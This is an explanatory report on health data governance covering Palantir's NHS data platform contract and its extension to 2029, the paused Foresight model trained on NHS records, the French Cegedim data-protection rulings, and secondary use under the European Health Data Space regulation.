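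*Why Palantir's UK Health Data System Matters Beyond Surveillance Fears* (Yan and Sethi, 2026) reports expert warnings that the platform would give a future British government the technical capacity for mass surveillance with health data. Replacing Palantir would not remove that capacity, since the government would still have a system that links records across the country. Reducing the risk would require legal limits on the government's use of the data or a design that makes some linkages impossible.

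### Who owns the code

NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023. It is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but the NHS committed only to the first three, from March 2024 to March 2027. The government could then extend it by two years and twice more by one year, to March 2031. Without an extension, the contract would have ended in March 2027, although MPs often call that date a "break clause". NHS England had until December 2026 to give notice.

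Wrigley and NHS England have disagreed about who owns the software. In the Westminster Hall debate of 16 April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Wrigley argued that the NHS was paying for a subscription that would leave it with "not one line" of software, and that Palantir owned any code written under the contract. NHS England maintains that it owns whatever it commissions, including the Canonical Data Model, a set of common definitions for hospital data, while Palantir keeps Foundry, the underlying commercial product. By June, Wrigley had softened his account, accepting that the NHS takes out what it brought in and describing most of the rest as shared.

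The table follows NHS England's account of ownership. Even if that account is right, a tool the NHS owns may not run without software it does not own.

| Part of the platform | Owner | What the NHS could take to a new supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | NHS bodies control them | All of them, since users can export data at any time |
| Common data definitions | NHS England | All of them |
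| Data-processing code written for the NHS | NHS England | Most of it, if it uses only open tools such as Python and Spark |
| Screens and workflows built on Foundry | NHS England | The design, but developers would have to rebuild whatever calls Foundry's functions |
| Foundry | Palantir | Nothing |
| Knowledge of how to run it all | Both, but Palantir keeps its own | What NHS staff have learned themselves |

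Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which each hospital has a safety deposit box. A hospital can move the contents to another bank, but it leaves behind some of the tools it used to make them. The most important of these is probably Foundry's "ontology", a map of things such as patients and beds and how they relate to each other. Shadbolt said other companies offer equivalents. He advised the committee to get a warranty that the NHS's own data model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property.

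In July 2025 an MP asked whether NHS England had stress-tested moving its data definitions, software interfaces and dashboards to other suppliers' systems. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), lists the open-source technologies involved and notes that the definitions are on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but does not mention a test. Without one, the claim that the NHS can switch suppliers rests on the wording of the contract and on engineers' guesses about how much of their code depends on Foundry.

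### How hard it would be to leave

Hospitals that had little in place before the platform arrived are the most at risk of depending on it. Hennessy told MPs that a trust moving from spreadsheets to a ready-made product gains the most and then finds it hardest to do without. Greater Manchester's care board built its system from separate components, any of which it can replace, and included general practitioners' records and social care data. Hospitals in the area still use the Palantir platform, so this example shows only that a care board can do without it.

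Thompson estimated that a national change of supplier would take one to three years, usually with the procurement running alongside the transition. The original procurement took more than fifteen months, though Bhayat noted that newer procurement law allows faster methods. Thompson also warned that the NHS would have to stop developing the current platform so that the new one could catch up, and that some benefits would be lost in the meantime. Gill pointed out that the government had already left other Palantir contracts, including one for the Homes for Ukraine scheme, but that system, unlike the NHS platform, did not schedule operations in more than a hundred hospitals.

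Under its contract, Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support if the agreement ends, according to Foxglove, a campaign group that has opposed the company's NHS work since 2020. Hegarty (2026) argues in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that ministers therefore never needed a replacement ready by March 2027. The support period reduces the danger that a hospital loses its scheduling system overnight, but it does not shorten the work of rebuilding.

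The NHS could also lose the service if Palantir went bankrupt, a commercial dispute arose or the US government ordered the company to stop. The contract gives the NHS the right to step in and take control of the service in an extreme event, and the supplier must test its disaster recovery every year. These rights would probably keep the platform running for a while, but maintaining Foundry for long without Palantir would be much harder. Vilboeuf called the same weakness in France a "kill switch".

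### Whether the platform helps patients

Disruption is a strong reason to keep the platform only if it works. According to Parallel Parliament, the government said in June that more than 100,000 additional patients had been treated in operating theatres since March 2024, "partly" through the platform. A minister had earlier suggested that the benefits could reach £2.4 billion over time. According to Wrigley, the government estimates that the programme will cost more than £1 billion over its lifetime.

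It is hard to tell how many of the 100,000 extra operations would have happened without the platform. If a hospital performed 200 operations a week while recovering from the pandemic and 240 a week two years later, having adopted the platform in between, a before-and-after count would put the platform's effect at 40 extra operations a week. But if similar hospitals without the platform went from 200 to 236 over the same period, its effect would be nearer four. Computer Weekly reports that the Health and Social Care Committee objected in a letter of 9 July that NHS England had measured improvements without showing that the platform caused them.

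Much of the early case for the platform came from a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, where supporters credited the platform with better use of operating theatres and a 28% fall in the waiting list for planned inpatient surgery. Waddell's *Sold on data* reports that the BMJ, a medical journal, re-examined the figures in April 2026 with an interrupted time series analysis, which extends the trend from before a change and checks whether later results depart from it. The journal argued that the gains might reflect recovery from the pandemic. It also cited internal NHS data that showed no meaningful difference between hospitals that had adopted the platform and those that had not. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, disputed the analysis, as reported in Digital Health's *Chelsea and Westminster FDP success ‘flawed’, finds analysis* (2026).

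The comparison with non-adopters is the more damaging part, but its results could depend on which hospitals joined. If hospitals with poor systems were keener to join, the platform could have brought a real gain even if adopters and non-adopters had equal results. If well-run hospitals joined first, the comparison would overstate the platform's benefit. Hennessy's survey of NHS data chiefs found mixed results, with benefits mostly where the previous systems were weak. The effect could therefore be small on average but large in a hospital that used to rely on paper.

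Foxglove investigated the national figures for operations and found that a third of the trusts using the platform's tools were performing fewer operations than before they joined. *How we revealed NHS England claims about Palantir’s FDP delivering benefit* (Squirrell, 2026) describes NHS England's claims as cherry-picked. Foxglove's finding is also a before-and-after comparison, so a strike or a closed theatre could explain some of the declines, but it does establish that results behind the national total differ greatly between trusts. The statistics watchdog criticised the government's claims too, and by July NHS England was retreating from its published figures, according to Digital Health's *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir’s role in the NHS*.

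Staff can use the platform to find people on waiting lists who have died, had the operation elsewhere or no longer need it, and remove them. Hennessy called them "ghost patients". Removing them is useful and shortens the list, but the remaining patients may wait as long as before, and other software can do the same job.

For cancer, Bhayat told MPs that 94,000 patients had benefited from tools that include Cancer 360, which brings a patient's test results and appointments together. That figure seems to count the people whose care involved the tools rather than measure how much sooner they were diagnosed. In August NHS England released data and credited a Palantir tool with cutting delays by as much as 28%, as Koopman (2026) reports in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to "no improvement"*. Because 28% is the largest reduction, it doesn't show what patients elsewhere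 could typically expect.

The government also cites the platform's delivery as evidence. By June the platform was live in 139 trusts, and in July 2025 it was among the 14% of major government projects rated "Green". The rating shows that a project is on track, not that it has benefited patients. Thompson took the number of trusts as a sign that hospitals want the platform, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because NHS England's October 2025 planning guidance told hospitals they "should" sign up. Bhayat insisted that this was never an obligation and that hospitals with better tools may keep them.

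NHS England commissioned an independent evaluation, led by Imperial College London, in February 2026, almost two years after the platform went live. It could produce much better evidence than supporters or critics have now, because trusts joined at different times and researchers can compare early joiners with those still waiting. On current evidence, the platform probably helps some poorly equipped hospitals, but nobody appears to have demonstrated a national benefit.

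### Trust in the supplier

Many opponents would object to Palantir even if every figure were correct. They cite its work for American immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, and remarks by its co-founder Peter Thiel, who has written that he no longer believes freedom and democracy are compatible. In March 2026 a coalition of unions, patient groups and human rights organisations asked every hospital in England to refuse the software, according to The BMJ's *Coalition urges NHS organisations to refuse to use controversial tech giant’s software* (2026). The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, supports a shared platform in principle but wants one that is "UK-owned" and trusted by doctors and patients.

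Gill answered that the NHS cannot choose suppliers by political preference and has to consider evidence, capability, value for money and compliance with the law. She added that proven breaches of international law would count. The rule is reasonable because a health service that rejected companies for their founders' opinions would invite litigation and have to decide whose opinions were acceptable. But trust also affects whether the platform works. According to a *Guardian* report that an MP cited at the June hearing, officials had warned ministers that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to add general practitioners' data.

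In September Gill's successor, James Frith, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was driving patients to opt out of sharing their data, with roughly 60,000 more opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). That is about one person in a thousand in England, too few to damage research much yet. If opt-outs continued at this pace for several years and were concentrated in particular areas or age groups, researchers would have fewer records from those areas or groups for training and testing medical AI.

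The opt-out also does little to limit Palantir's access to patient records. It stops the NHS from using confidential records for research and planning, but not for the patient's own care. A woman who opts out because of Palantir would probably still have her operation scheduled on Palantir's software, while a university studying her disease would lose her record. Her decision therefore slightly increases the risk of badly trained models.

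Greater Manchester's experience suggests that trust can be built. Hennessy credited years of public engagement for his care board's ability to connect general practitioners' records, and the board respects opt-outs. The suppliers there have drawn less controversy, which must have helped, but asking people before linking their data also helped.

### The decision to stay until 2029

In the April debate, Wrigley asked for a staged exit and a new tender for British companies. Zubir Ahmed, the minister who replied, defended the platform but left open who would run it in future. On 3 June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report on digital government that identifies lock-in to a few large suppliers as a barrier to reform. The committee urged ministers to let the contract end in 2027 and either build a replacement in-house or find a British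 provider (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). It also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026 (Computer Weekly, *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*).

A week later the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, confirmed that the government was reviewing every aspect of the contract. The Health and Social Care Committee, whose hearing led to Gill's apology, agreed with the science committee. In a July letter, it called for an alternative by spring 2027 and warned that "serious mistrust" could deter patients from sharing data, according to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026).

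The timetable disadvantaged both committees. In June, Ben Coleman, a Labour MP, pressed Bhayat to decide by the summer, because a new supplier could not be ready by March if ministers waited until December. Bhayat replied that the commercial review would report in early autumn. Marsden (2026) reports in *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* that by November ministers had concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive". No one could have replaced the platform in the four months that remained, but ministers had let most of the available time pass.

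On 16 November Frith told MPs that the government would extend the contract by two years, to March 2029, and begin procurement for its successor in the second half of 2027. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The new tender will favour open standards and leave more room for British technology, though foreign companies may bid. According to *UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026), Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. The company welcomed the decision as good news for patients and promised to invest more in the UK.

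Foxglove saw the lock-in it had warned about for years. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) also quotes an email in which Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs how the company would use the two years to position itself for future contracts.

If ministers had let the contract end in March 2027, as campaigners wanted, and used the full 24 months of termination support, Palantir would still have been running the platform until about March 2029, as it would under the extension. In the meantime, the extension lets more hospitals join and developers keep building tools, which helps patients if the tools work but makes leaving harder. Ending the contract would have frozen much of that work, but it would have committed the government to leaving, which it can still postpone under the extension.

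A postponement looks likely on the government's dates. It expects the procurement to take 18 months, so the NHS would choose a supplier around January 2029 if the process starts in July 2027, two months before the extension ends, or around June 2029 if it starts in December 2027, after the extension ends. Neither date leaves time to move more than a hundred hospitals. The government would have to use the first of the one-year options or the termination support, unless the NHS keeps Palantir or begins the transition before choosing a supplier.

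Imperial's final report is also due in 2029, so bidders will probably have submitted their offers before anyone knows which tools helped patients. Interim results in 2027 would be more useful, as would a trial in which engineers rebuild one hospital's instance on other software before the tender opens. The trial would cost far less than a failed national migration, and ministers would learn how much of the platform the NHS could keep if it changed supplier.

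## Records kept at home: the Foresight model and the Cegedim rulings

Palantir may not train AI on NHS records, but NHS England has let university researchers train a model, Foresight, on the coded records of some 57 million people in England. They worked inside a computer system that NHS England controls, and neither the records nor the model was allowed to leave it. NHS England still stopped the project in May 2025, after general practitioners (GPs) objected to the use of data they had supplied for Covid research. In France, the CNIL fined companies in the French group Cegedim over data they had taken from French doctors and pharmacies. Neither dispute involved a foreign court or intelligence agency.

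### What Foresight predicts

Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, using the same method by which a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word of a text. In *Foresight*, Ellershaw (2025) explains that software turns each record into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, operations, medicines and so on, with markers for the passing of time. During training, the model repeatedly guesses the next code from the ones before it, and the real record supplies the right answer.

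To estimate a woman's risk of a heart attack, the trained model generates a plausible next event, adds it to her history, generates another, and continues until a simulated year has passed. It repeats this many times. If 30 of 1,000 simulated years include a heart attack, her estimated risk is 3%. The same simulations also provide risk estimates for any other condition among the model's 40,000 or so codes, so nobody has to train a separate model for each disease.

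The model is small by the standards of AI companies. It has 243 million parameters, and the team trained it in four days on eight Nvidia graphics processors in the UK. The team borrowed only the design of Meta's Llama 2 and started from random parameters, although the news site DESIblitz describes the model as powered by Llama 2. *Foresight* (2022) presents an earlier version that also drew on the free text of hospital notes. The national version's data include no notes, blood tests or scans, and the team calls the data "broad but shallow" in NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

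The dataset's breadth could help patients whom smaller datasets miss, such as people with rare diseases. The records run from November 2018 to December 2023, and the team's counts of the events in them range from 8 to 13 billion. *Foresight-SDE*, by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, reports 51 million patients instead of 57 million. The team planned to check the model's predictions for about 1,500 diseases, separately by age, sex and ethnicity, and compare them with those of a simple statistical model that ignores the order of events. The comparison matters because a hospital has little reason to use a model of this kind if a much simpler one does as well.

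### A Covid dataset and a general model

NHS England runs the Secure Data Environment in which the team worked, but American companies supplied the computing. Amazon Web Services provided the cloud servers, and Databricks provided the software for training at scale. NHS England maintains that neither could see the data, the model or its results. The CLOUD Act applies to Amazon as it does to Microsoft, so the French argument about hosting could have arisen here too, but the GPs' argument was about permission.

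In 2020 the NHS began collecting the coded medical history of almost every GP patient in England, for Covid purposes only. The collection excluded patients who had registered an objection to sharing their GP data. An agreement then gave a consortium of universities access to these and other NHS records for research on Covid and heart disease. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute, led the consortium through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. Foresight was one of dozens of projects under this agreement.

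The team registered Foresight as a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", with the stated aim of predicting the disease's direct and indirect effects. That is a plausible Covid project, since the pandemic delayed treatment for many other illnesses. But when the researchers announced the model in May 2025, they emphasised predicting heart attacks, hospital admissions and new diagnoses so that doctors could intervene early. NHS England's case study also lists uses beyond Covid among the project's aims. A model that learns from every code in the record can make predictions about any disease, so the Covid restriction could limit only how people used it, and the GPs had to rely on the researchers to comply.

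Each GP practice is the controller of its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). The partners who run the practice decide what to share and are legally responsible for it. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners was "very surprised and extremely concerned" to learn of Foresight. On 29 May the committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, and to pause the project. NHS England paused it the same day.

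NHS England replied that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). This was true but did not answer the complaint, because the group gave its advice in June 2020 and July 2021 (Merron, *Medical Records*, a health minister's written answer, 2025), and work on Foresight began in 2023. Another independent committee reviewed the agreement repeatedly until late 2022, but neither it nor its successor looked at individual projects. The consortium's own board approved those, although NHS England's representative on the board also had to agree to each one (Parallel Parliament).

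Patients had less say than the GPs. Those who had objected to sharing their GP records were left out of the GP data, but their hospital and vaccination records could still be included. Because of the pandemic, the NHS did not apply the national opt-out. The campaign group medConfidential accepts that exception for genuine Covid work. If Foresight was really a general project, the NHS did not have that reason to ignore the opt-out.

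ZME Science reports that nobody can remove one person's record from a trained model. However, the team could delete the record from the training data and train the model again, since training took only four days. The greater obstacle is that NHS England did not offer patients that choice.

### The pause and the regulator's finding

In June 2025 NHS England stopped letting the consortium approve its own projects and sent the pending ones to its independent Advisory Group for Data. The group did not support most of them, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). Most later passed after revision. HDR UK never submitted Foresight, so the group has not given an opinion on it.

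The ICO investigated after a complaint. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that HDR UK told the ICO it had made no decisions about access, and that the ICO then found that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not. The complaint against HDR UK therefore went no further. Outsiders cannot fully check the ICO's reasoning because it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England in response to a request (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

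medConfidential believes that a preprint the researchers published in August 2026 contradicts HDR UK's account, because it directs people who want the data to an HDR UK email address. This is weak evidence, since whoever answers enquiries need not make the decisions. The approval procedure is stronger evidence. A board that HDR UK's centre organised chose the projects and NHS England's representative could block them, which looks more like a shared decision than one by NHS England alone.

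The project was still on hold in the autumn of 2026. Before the pause, the team had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had measured their accuracy, but it had not yet asked NHS staff to check any results for release. Supporters therefore cannot show how well Foresight predicts illness, and nobody can estimate what patients have lost through the pause. NHS England nonetheless credits the model with "significant potential benefits" in its case study.

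A government notice in February 2026 made NHS England legally responsible for sharing the GP records of people who volunteered for approved studies such as UK Biobank, according to the British Heart Foundation's *Government announces GP data from volunteers to be shared for research*. Practices no longer have to approve each volunteer's data separately. medConfidential objects that this breaks the Covid-only promise, but the volunteers had agreed to share their records with the study. Nobody asked the people whose records are in Foresight's data, and the notice does not cover projects like Foresight.

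The government's planned Single Patient Record may bring a larger change. Press reports in May suggested that a bill would order GPs and hospitals to supply data for it. BMA (2026) responded that GPs had no part in deciding who would have access or which company would run it, and asked for an audit trail in the NHS App that shows patients who has opened their records. Ali worries that control will pass from clinicians to politicians. GPs' position as controllers protected patients in 2025, when a letter from GP representatives stopped a national project. But research would be very slow if more than 6,000 practices had to approve every study. An independent committee that included GPs and examined each project would keep most of the protection without the delay.

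### Whether the model remembers patients

While Foresight stays in the Secure Data Environment, only approved researchers can query it. If NHS England ever let hospitals use the model elsewhere, parts of patients' records might leave with it, stored in its parameters. The model is too small to have stored most of its training data. The codes for eight billion events would fill about 15 gigabytes, even without dates, while its 243 million parameters take up one gigabyte at most. But models tend to memorise unusual sequences, which general patterns do not help them predict, so a patient with a rare disease is more at risk than one with high blood pressure.

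An attacker who knew part of a man's medical history could enter it into Foresight and see what the model adds. If the model predicted HIV with high confidence, it might be repeating his record or drawing a reasonable inference from his other illnesses. Testers can tell the difference by comparing the model's accuracy in completing the histories of patients in the training data with its accuracy for similar patients outside that data. If it is much more accurate for the training patients, it has memorised some of their histories.

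The law firm CMS warns in *When AI forgets to forget* (2026) that models of hospital records may reveal sensitive details even if their developers trained them on de-identified records. Researchers at MIT tested a publicly available model for this and found that the risk of a leak grows with what the attacker already knows. But a leak is far more dangerous if the attacker needs only an age and two diagnoses than if he must supply a dozen dated test results to learn one more fact, because someone with that many results probably has the record already.

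Nobody appears to have published such a test of Foresight. Chris Tomlinson, who leads the project at University College London, told *New Scientist* in May 2025 that the team had not yet tested for memorisation but was looking into it. The evaluation plan in Ellershaw's slides covers accuracy and differences between groups of patients, but not memorisation. The pause has presumably kept the team from running a memorisation test, although NHS England could allow one without reopening the project.

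medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes that researchers keep such models inside the secure environment and release only what they learn from them, such as which patients respond to a drug. That would protect privacy well. But hospitals could not use a published finding to calculate a particular patient's risk from thousands of codes, so those that wanted individual predictions would have to send records to the environment and get the results back.

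### The Cegedim and GERS fines

Cegedim Santé sells software in which French doctors keep their patients' files. It invited some of its users to join a panel and collected coded data from their files, and its clients used the data for studies. In September 2024 the CNIL fined the company 800,000 euros. Cegedim Santé maintained that the data were anonymous, which would have put them outside the GDPR. The CNIL found that they were only pseudonymised and that the company had needed CNIL authorisation. It also objected that when a doctor looked up a patient's reimbursement history, the software automatically copied it into the file, where Cegedim Santé could collect it.

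The CNIL also fined GERS and Santestat, two companies in the same group. On 13 February 2026 the Conseil d'État rejected three appeals, one by Cegedim Santé and two by GERS, which had by then succeeded Santestat, according to Digital Policy Alert's *France*.

The companies argued that they identified patients and customers only by codes. According to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, the Conseil d'État considered the other data in the records, which included age, sex, illnesses and treatments, with the date and sometimes the exact time of each consultation or purchase. The pharmacy data also contained an identifier for the prescribing doctor, whose name anyone could find online, and until 2022 the companies collected a regional code as well. Someone with ordinary spreadsheet software and the companies' own lists of codes could reconstruct a patient's course of care and identify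 the patient.

The judges held that it made no difference whether the companies had ever identified anyone. Data remain personal if the company that holds them could identify people by reasonable means, unless the risk of identification is insignificant. A company therefore cannot avoid the GDPR by promising not to identify anyone.

In France, as in England, doctors are the controllers of their patients' files, but Cegedim Santé also became a controller when it used the data for its own studies. Doctors who joined the panel could not authorise this use on their patients' behalf. The company's French ownership did not prevent the infringement, though it may have made the company easier to inspect.

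### How a few codes single out one person

Suppose a woman in a French region of six million people collected a cholesterol medicine on Tuesday 9 March 2021 while a colleague was with her. The colleague knows her year of birth and her doctor's name, and later obtains a coded pharmacy dataset covering the whole region. The figures below are rough assumptions.

| What the colleague knows | Women who match |
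|---|---|
| She lives in the region | 3,000,000 |
| She was born in 1961 | 40,000 |
| She takes a common cholesterol medicine (one in ten) | 4,000 |
| She collected a monthly box on 9 March (one of 26 opening days) | About 150 |
| Her prescriber is one particular GP out of 5,000 | Almost certainly only her |

If the 150 women were spread evenly over the 5,000 GPs, the chance that another of them had the same doctor would be about 3%. None of these details is secret or medically unusual. Once the colleague finds the woman's row, her code links it to everything else she bought, perhaps including an antidepressant or a medicine for HIV. If the treatment were rare, the colleague would need even fewer details, which is why the Conseil d'État considered the risk particularly high in such cases.

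An NHS England spokesperson argued that Foresight's training data were anonymous, so the GDPR would not apply. medConfidential replied in its complaint that a woman who has given birth three times is almost certainly the only one with those three dates. Few mothers would have had three births in the five years of Foresight's data, but two dates are often enough to identify a mother. About 1,600 women give birth in England on an average day. Perhaps 40% of them have another child in the period, on one of a thousand or so possible dates, so on average fewer than one other mother would share both dates. This makes it hard to accept that records this detailed are anonymous.

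But re-identifying a woman in Foresight's data would be harder than in the French example, because the colleague would have to be an approved researcher, work in a monitored system and break its rules. Access controls reduce the chance that someone tries, but they don't make the data anonymous. An organisation can use a motivated intruder test to measure how easily people can be identified. In this test, someone with ordinary skills and no inside knowledge tries to identify people in the data. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) applies the method to data from a search engine. A health ministry could commission the same test before releasing a training set.

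### When coded data stop being personal

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, objected that the SRB had not told them that Deloitte would receive data about them.

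The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If the codes in practice prevent a recipient from identifying people, even by combining the data with other information, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB held the key to the codes, and it had to judge from its own position, when it collected the comments, whether people could be identified. It therefore had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

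The English Court of Appeal also looked at the controller's position in a 2026 case about a cyberattack on the retailer DSG. It ruled that a company must protect data from which it can identify people, even if the thieves could not (Bevan Brittan, 2026). A hospital therefore cannot excuse weak security by saying that the stolen records were coded.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would put this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The proposal would also let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data are no longer personal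 for certain organisations. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged the legislators to reject the new definition, which they said went beyond the Court's case law.

These rules would affect a hospital in Lyon that wanted to send its coded mammograms and diagnoses to a company in Boston to train a model, while keeping the key to the codes.

| Rule | For the hospital | For the company in Boston |
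|---|---|---|
| Conseil d'État, February 2026 | Personal data | Personal if the company could identify patients by reasonable means |
| *EDPS v SRB* | Personal data, and the hospital must tell patients who receives them | Perhaps not personal, if the coding really prevents identification |
| Digital Omnibus, as proposed | Personal data | Not personal if the company itself cannot identify patients, even if a later recipient could |

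*EDPS v SRB* concerned the duty to inform people, so it did not settle whether the transfer rules apply when the recipient cannot identify anyone. A careful hospital would assume that they do, because the data are personal in its own hands when it sends them. It would therefore still need the Data Privacy Framework or standard contractual clauses. The Omnibus text would strengthen the argument that the transfer rules do not apply, and it could also weaken protection after the export. If the GDPR did not cover the company's copy, only the contract with the hospital would prevent the company from passing it to a data broker. The GDPR might apply again once the broker matched the images with other data, but the hospital would have trouble finding out.

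For detailed records, the choice of rule makes less difference than one would expect from the political argument. A training set with exact dates, treatments and doctors' names would remain personal data under all three rules, because the Boston company could probably identify some patients with ordinary tools. The Omnibus would matter most for sparse data, such as mammograms with an age band and a yes-or-no cancer label. Developers could use those with less paperwork, and patients would run little extra risk if the hospital had removed the details from the file headers and the company did not resell the images.

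### Thefts from domestic holders

Later in February 2026, French television reported that attackers had copied administrative files on about 15 million patients from Cegedim Santé's software for doctors. The company had noticed abnormal requests through doctors' accounts in late 2025, and the attack affected about 1,500 doctors. Most of the files contained names, dates of birth and contact details. More than 100,000 also included notes typed by doctors, some about very private matters.

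That comes to an average of 10,000 patients per doctor. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would take 400 working days to open that many files. A limit on how many files one account could open in a day would have slowed the theft, and an alert could have exposed it early. Neither measure depended on Cegedim's nationality, and a SecNumCloud host would not have helped much if the attackers used accounts that the software accepted as genuine.

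In an earlier theft, attackers also reached a large amount of data through ordinary user accounts. In early 2024 they used health professionals' stolen logins to get into Viamedis and Almerys, two French companies that process payments for supplementary health insurers. They obtained the social security numbers and insurance details of more than 33 million people, about half the French population, but no medical records.

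Authorised users can do as much damage. In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that confidential health records from UK Biobank, a British charity that follows half a million volunteers, had been exposed online. According to medConfidential, the platform on which researchers were supposed to analyse the data had a function for downloading all of it. According to ICO (2026), a healthcare professional at the London Clinic, a private hospital, misused medical information and offered to disclose it for money, and the regulator issued a formal caution.

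Nobody has reported a leak of this kind from the environment that holds Foresight, where NHS staff check every result before it leaves. The same rule would have made UK Biobank's volunteers safer.

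## The European Health Data Space

Nobody could take results out of the system that held Foresight until NHS staff had checked them. A similar rule will bind every EU country from March 2029 under Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which the European Union adopted in February 2025 to create the European Health Data Space. The regulation lets doctors see the records of patients from other EU countries. Chapter IV, on secondary use, also obliges hospitals, insurers and many companies to supply the health data they hold for approved purposes, including training AI. Each country must set up or choose at least one public authority, called a health data access body, to handle applications.

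### From application to permit

Suppose in 2030 a company in Lyon wants to train a program that finds breast cancer on mammograms, using images from France, Finland and Portugal. Under Article 67 it sends a single application to the French access body, and the system forwards it to the Finnish and Portuguese bodies. The company names everyone who will see the data, explains how patients could benefit and describes the computing power it needs. It must also show that anonymous data would not be enough, which should be easy for scans linked to later diagnoses. The access body then supplies coded records, and under Article 66 only that body or a trusted third party may hold the key to the code.

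Article 53 lists the permitted purposes. Only public bodies may use the data for public health, policymaking and official statistics. Companies and universities can apply to use it for the other purposes, including scientific research, which covers training and testing algorithms as long as the aim is to benefit patients or those who care for them.

Article 54 forbids the company to use the data for advertising, to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons, or to make decisions against people, such as denying them a job or raising their insurance premiums. These bans are wider than the two in French law, but it is less clear that they apply to the use of a finished model. An insurer that bought the Lyon program and ran it on its own customers' scans would be using its customers' data, not the training records, so Article 54 might not stop it, though other laws might.

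Each access body decides on its own country's data. It may recognise another body's permit but does not have to, so one application can get three different answers. A body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by three more. Hospitals then have three months to supply the images, with a possible three-month extension, and the body has two months to open the data to the company. The whole process can take eight months under the ordinary limits and fourteen with both extensions, and the body can also extend the last step. A permit can run for ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more.

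A large hospital can keep its records in-house if the state designates it as a trusted data holder under Article 72. The hospital then assesses applications for its own data and hosts the researchers, although the access body still issues the permit. This comes closest to the local control that InterHop wants in France. But the procedure covers only applications that need data from a single trusted holder, so the Lyon company's application does not qualify.

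### Inside the secure environment

A company that trains AI on data from the European Health Data Space never receives its own copy of the records. Under Article 73, its named staff log in to a secure processing environment, where they can see only the data its permit covers. The health data access body keeps the access logs for at least a year and must arrange regular audits, including some by third parties. Article 74 makes the company the controller of the data processing it does there and the access body its processor. This division of roles is odd because the access body also decides what the company may take out of the environment.

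The company can download only non-personal data, and the access body reviews each request. A table of results by age group is easy to review, but the trained model the company wants is much harder. Article 61 requires the output of a project to be anonymous, but a model can memorise some of its training examples, and the regulation sets no test for deciding when a model is anonymous. Approving every model would weaken the download rule where it matters most, but refusing every model would make the permission to train algorithms pointless. A sensible condition for release would be a memorisation test of the kind nobody has yet published for Foresight. The Commission could require one in its detailed rules for secure environments.

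A user who extracts personal data or tries to identify a patient risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The access body can also exclude the user from the whole system for up to five years.

A company with a data permit must publish its results within 18 months of finishing its work, which should reveal some failures as well as successes. It is unclear whether the results include the model itself. One of the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, expresses a hope for products at "affordable and fair prices", but Article 68 does not make price a condition of the permit. A company could therefore train a model on public records and charge public hospitals as much as they will pay for it.

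If the company's radiologists see a tumour on a scan that other doctors had read as normal, the company must tell the access body. The access body then informs the hospital that supplied the scan, and the hospital tells the patient or her doctor, unless she has asked not to know.

### Who can refuse

Patients take part by default, but Article 71 lets them opt out at any time without giving a reason, and opt back in later. According to recital 52, countries may no longer require patients' consent for this kind of research, although they may adopt stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and data from wellness apps.

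The opt-out excludes a person's data only from permits approved afterward. If a woman in Lyon opts out in May 2030, a company that received a ten-year permit in April can keep using her mammograms until 2040. Her opt-out also has no effect on a dataset in which the holder can no longer identify her record, because the holder does not have to keep extra information for that purpose.

A country may also pass a law that lets public health bodies, or others working for them, use the records of people who have opted out. They would have to show that they could not obtain the data in time by other means, and any research would have to serve an important public interest. The Lyon company could not use this exception for its own product, but it might be able to if a health ministry commissioned the program. Police and courts cannot apply for permits, but they keep their existing powers to obtain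 health records, so this restriction does little to protect a patient who fears her own government.

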